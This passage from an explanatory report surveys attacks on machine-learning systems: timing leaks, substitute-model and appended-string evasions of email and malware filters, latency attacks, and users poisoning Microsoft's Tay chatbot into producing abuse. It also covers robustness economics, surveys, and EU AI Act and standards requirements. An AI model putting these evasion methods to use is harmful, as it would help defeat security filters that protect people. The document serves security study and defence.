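An attacker who can time a detector's responses can change an image at random, keep the changes that shorten the response time, and repeat until the detector no longer reports the object. The resulting adversarial examples needed smaller L2 changes than those from an attack that used only labels. Timing alone also allowed dataset inference, which tests whether a model's developer trained it on a particular dataset. The timing leak therefore helps attacks on both integrity and privacy.

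Gu and colleagues treat such leaks separately from latency attacks because the attacker doesn't have to cause extra work. A defence against latency attacks can leave these leaks in place. For example, a work budget of 1,000 boxes limits the longest delay, but an image with 20 boxes still finishes sooner than one with 200. Random delays hide the difference only until the attacker averages enough measurements.

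Constant-time execution removes the timing signal by making every image take equally long. It also prevents an attacker from slowing that stage with a crafted image. But every ordinary image then takes as long as the slowest one allowed. If NMS always did the work for 1,000 boxes, it would make 499,500 comparisons for an image that now needs at most 378.

### Combinations left untested

None of these studies ran adversarial, inversion and latency attacks on the same network. They also did not measure whether differentially private training changes a network's worst-case running time, or whether training a network to resist slowdown changes how much it reveals about its training data.

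A privacy defence could increase the computation a network uses on ordinary inputs. Suppose a two-class network stops at an early exit when its confidence reaches 90%. If the scores there are 4 and 0, its confidence is 98%, so it stops. If the developer divides the scores by 4 to hinder membership inference, confidence falls to 73% and the network continues to the next layer. The developer could avoid this by scaling only the scores that users see, but would notice the problem only by measuring computation again after adding the defence.

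## Attacks on deployed systems, and what laws and standards require to be tested

Researchers carried out most of the attacks described so far in a laboratory, on networks they had trained or downloaded. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, keeps the fullest public collection of attacks on systems in use, *ATLAS* (2026). It labels each case an "incident" if a real adversary was responsible and an "exercise" if researchers were. It also rates techniques as realized (used in a real incident), demonstrated (shown on a realistic system) or feasible (shown only in research).

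| Attack | By researchers on a live product | By real adversaries | ATLAS rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples | Proofpoint's email filter, Cylance's malware detector | Altered logos on phishing pages | Realized if made by hand, demonstrated if computed |
| Model inversion | None known | None known | Feasible |
| Latency attacks | Microsoft's Azure translator | None known | Feasible |
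| Poisoning that makes a model unusable | None known | Microsoft's Tay chatbot | Realized |

### The documented cases

In 2019, researchers at Silent Break Security built a copy of Proofpoint's email filter and used it to learn which wording gave malicious emails a better score. The emails then got past the real filter. This is the substitute attack described earlier, and the US National Vulnerability Database has an entry for it. The same year, the firm Skylight Cyber found that adding a single string to the end of malicious files got them past Cylance's detector.

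The clearest case from real adversaries involved a much cruder method, altering company logos by hand on phishing pages. These pages were in the logs of a commercial phishing detector. The most common changes were restyling the company name (25 cases), blurring (23) and cropping (20), according to PromptRiskDB, which reproduces the ATLAS record. The altered logos fooled the model that detects brand impersonation, but other parts of the detector flagged the pages.

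Two frauds in ATLAS involved much more money, but neither used adversarial examples as defined earlier. In California, a man filed at least 180 false unemployment claims and received at least $3.4 million. He put photographs of himself in wigs on forged driving licences, then wore the same wigs in the selfies that the identity service ID.me compared with the licence photographs. The face matching was correct, since both pictures showed the same man, but the fraud succeeded because the forged licences were accepted.

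In the other fraud, two people in China got past a tax office's face recognition by hijacking the camera feed, and collected $77 million through fake invoices. A network with perfect robust accuracy would not have stopped them, because they replaced the camera's input instead of slightly altering it. MITRE nevertheless describes the fraud elsewhere as an adversarial attack on a facial recognition system.

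ATLAS describes no case of model inversion against a live product. Adversaries do query models on a large scale to extract things other than training data. Anthropic reported, for example, that three Chinese laboratories had used about 24,000 accounts and 16 million queries to copy Claude's abilities by training their own models on its answers. The lack of recorded inversion cases is only weak evidence that nobody tries it, because an attacker who has the weights can work offline, where the victim can't detect the attack.

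The best example of a latency attack on a live product is still Shumailov and colleagues' 2020 attack on Azure's translator, yet ATLAS rates such inputs as only feasible. In a 2023 exercise, a researcher carried out a denial-of-service attack on MathGPT, a website that asked a language model to write programs and then ran them. The harm came from running a program the model had written, not from extra computation inside the network.

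The security firm Sysdig found criminals using stolen credentials to access cloud-hosted language models, and estimated the worst-case cost to the account holder at $46,000 a day. The criminals needed only ordinary requests, so a limit on computation per request would have done little to stop them.

Tay, which Microsoft released in 2016, learned from the people who talked to it. Users of the website 4chan fed it abuse until it produced abuse too, and Microsoft withdrew it within 24 hours. ATLAS also lists a "poisoning" of VirusTotal, a service for sharing virus samples, in which someone submitted many altered copies of one ransomware program. The record contains no report that any model became less accurate as a result, so this case is weaker evidence than Tay.

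### Whether real attackers compute gradients

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue that research has concentrated on attacks that criminals have little reason to use. Attackers choose the easiest method that works, and guessing often works. Many also can't see the model they are attacking. Facebook's spam defences, for instance, have several layers that mix machine learning with other techniques. The first layers block attacks that depend on many queries, and a spammer may learn the outcome late or not at all, so they have little information for estimating a gradient.

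Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and found no incident caused by adversarial examples. They then examined phishing pages from a commercial detector, which had been uncertain about some 9,000 samples in July 2022. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. A small subset of the rest used tricks known for decades.

In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team 608. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The winning team was the last to submit a solution and the third-placed team the first, so a count of queries leaves out the time people spent. Yet of the 88 papers on adversarial machine learning that four leading security conferences published from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a cost in money.

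Work on network intrusion detectors, which look for attacks in network traffic, reaches a similar conclusion. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) calls gradient attacks impractical against these detectors, because outsiders can't query the detector and the measurements it uses constrain one another. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) also calls them impractical. But both papers cite Apruzzese's work for the claim that no real attacker has been caught computing gradients, so they don't add independent evidence on that point.

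The phishing study also sampled only pages on which the detector was uncertain, so it would have missed strong attacks. These aim for a confident wrong answer, as Biggio and colleagues did in 2013, and the detector would have classed such pages as harmless. Apruzzese and colleagues concede in their slides that they cannot yet prove their claim.

Attackers can sometimes obtain a model's weights. In 2025 the firm Skyld recovered models from the Google Photos app for Android, including some encrypted on disk, which it captured after the app decrypted them. Apruzzese and colleagues themselves cite a 2021 study in which 41% of mobile apps that used machine learning had no protection for their models.

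*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) gives a different reply, arguing that an attacker without gradients could run much the same search by trying random changes and keeping the best. The paper's own attack uses the gradient to pick promising changes, so it is a quick way to find weaknesses that a patient attacker might also find by guessing. This seems to me a good reason to test with gradients, though it doesn't show that every weakness is worth fixing.

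### When a robust model is worth its cost

Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2025), try to work out when the payment is worthwhile. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, z the accuracy lost by making it robust, and p the share of inputs that are attacks. An ordinary error costs cₙ and a successful attack costs cₐ. If every attack beats the ordinary model, while the robust model is as accurate on attacks as on other inputs, the two models cost the same when

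cₐ · p · (A − z) = cₙ · (1 − p) · z

(The printed version leaves out one z.) If both kinds of error are equally harmful, this reduces to z = A · p. With 95% accuracy, and if 1% of inputs are attacks, a robust model is worth having only if it loses less than 0.95 percentage points of accuracy.

Current robust models lose far more than that. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 described earlier lost 12.5 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNet. If 1% of its inputs were attacks, a successful attack would have to do about 19 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake to justify the loss. The factor rises to about 35 if the calculation uses the model's lower accuracy under attack, and neither figure includes any extra training cost. An attack that gets a fraudulent loan approved might do that much harm to a bank, but an attack on a program that sorts holiday photographs would not.

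Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies should first change the system around the model. However, their formula treats the share of attacks, p, as fixed. Once an easy way past a filter becomes known, more people will use it, so a company that sees few attacks today may be underestimating p.

### What practitioners report

Surveys mostly show that firms give these attacks a low priority. Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed people at 28 organisations and found that most lacked the tools to protect against, detect and respond to attacks on their models. Raff and colleagues report that only six of the 28 were ready to assign staff to building robust models. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) describes a 2021 study of 72 practitioners that found little awareness of the threats because functionality came before security.

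In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) asked 139 practitioners about attacks they had experienced and attacks they feared. They found nothing that predicted which organisations would be exposed to threats, but organisations that had been exposed, or expected to be targets, had put more defences in place. People who already knew about machine learning security perceived the threats differently, which suggests that low concern partly reflects low awareness.

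These figures are several years old, and they measure attitudes more than testing. A firm that never tests for inversion or for inputs that slow a network down is unlikely to notice such attacks. Better incident reporting might provide the missing evidence. *Position* (2024) notes that the European Union's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents, including those in which an attacker manipulated the system.

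### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 15 of the AI Act requires "high-risk" systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. These include systems used in hiring, education, credit and law enforcement. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against data poisoning, poisoned pre-trained components, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. Model inversion would ordinarily count as a confidentiality attack, though the article doesn't name it.

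No provider has to comply with Article 15 yet. The obligations were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect six days earlier, as National Law Review reports. The law firm Cuatrecasas explains that the amending law postpones sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the Act, which include Article 15. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026).

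The high-risk list leaves out biometric systems that only confirm that people are who they claim to be, so Article 15 may not apply to an office door that checks a face against the photograph on a staff card.

Article 15 sets no minimum robust accuracy, perturbation budget or limit on leakage, and names no test. It leaves these details to technical standards. The draft standard prEN 18282 covers the cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems. According to the scope published by StandICT.eu, it will address the attacks listed in Article 15 and provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a protective measure achieves its goal. These criteria could make assessments more consistent, but they are not a minimum score that every system must reach.

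The draft was open for comment from 15 May to 14 July 2026, according to the project's public record, CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). A formal vote normally follows, but CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) allows AI standards to skip it if the comment stage goes well, leaving any remaining comments for the next version. Once the EU lists a finished standard in its Official Journal, regulators will presume that a provider who follows it meets the part of the law it covers.

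Neither Article 15's list nor the draft's scope mentions attacks that make a system slower or more expensive to run. These attacks may still be covered, because the list is not exhaustive and the article also requires resilience against attempts to alter a system's "use, outputs or performance". The Act defines performance as the ability to achieve the intended purpose. A system that warns of a pedestrian two seconds too late has failed at its purpose, but a translator can still achieve its purpose when it costs more to run. A provider could therefore reasonably conclude that the law requires testing whether an attack can make a system miss its deadlines, but not whether it can raise the electricity bill.

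Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" have had a separate duty to carry out and document adversarial testing, which broadly means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. The Act doesn't list which attacks to try.

### International standards and voluntary guidance

ISO/IEC 24029 is the international series on the robustness of neural networks. Its first part, a technical report from 2021, surveys statistical, formal and empirical ways to assess robustness. The second part, published in 2023, explains how to choose and apply formal methods. It covers properties such as stability, which the verifiers described earlier try to prove.

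The user has to choose the property and the set of inputs, so two companies could follow the same standard and prove very different things. The series doesn't cover model inversion or the computing resources a network uses, and it is binding only if a law or contract refers to it. NIST's guidance, including the taxonomy used earlier, is voluntary too.

Voluntary guidance addresses the computing resources a system uses more directly than Article 15 does. In July 2026, MITRE added a recommendation to limit the time, memory, computation and output that each request can use, as well as the retries and tool calls that AI agents can make. These limits amount to work budgets, and they apply to the whole workflow because one request may set off many others.

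### Open testing tools

The free tools cover adversarial examples far better than the other attacks:

| Tool | Adversarial examples | Model inversion | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CleverHans, Foolbox | Yes | No | No |
| AutoAttack | Yes, for image classifiers | No | No |
| Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) | Yes | The 2015 pixel search | The Overload attack on object detectors |

ART also includes poisoning and membership inference. The 2015 pixel search fails on deep face recognisers, so a developer who runs it on a modern network and recovers nothing learns very little. A serious test would need the research code for a later attack such as PPA.

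To test running cost in models other than object detectors, testers also depend on code released with individual papers. MITRE warns that attackers can use the public libraries too, which weakens the economic argument against gradient attacks. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security firm Sophos, said in 2022 that the expensive part for a criminal was building a tool that could produce many varied attacks without an obvious signature, not the optimisation. AI agents had begun to write attack programs in AutoAdvExBench by 2025, so the cost of building such a tool may be falling too.
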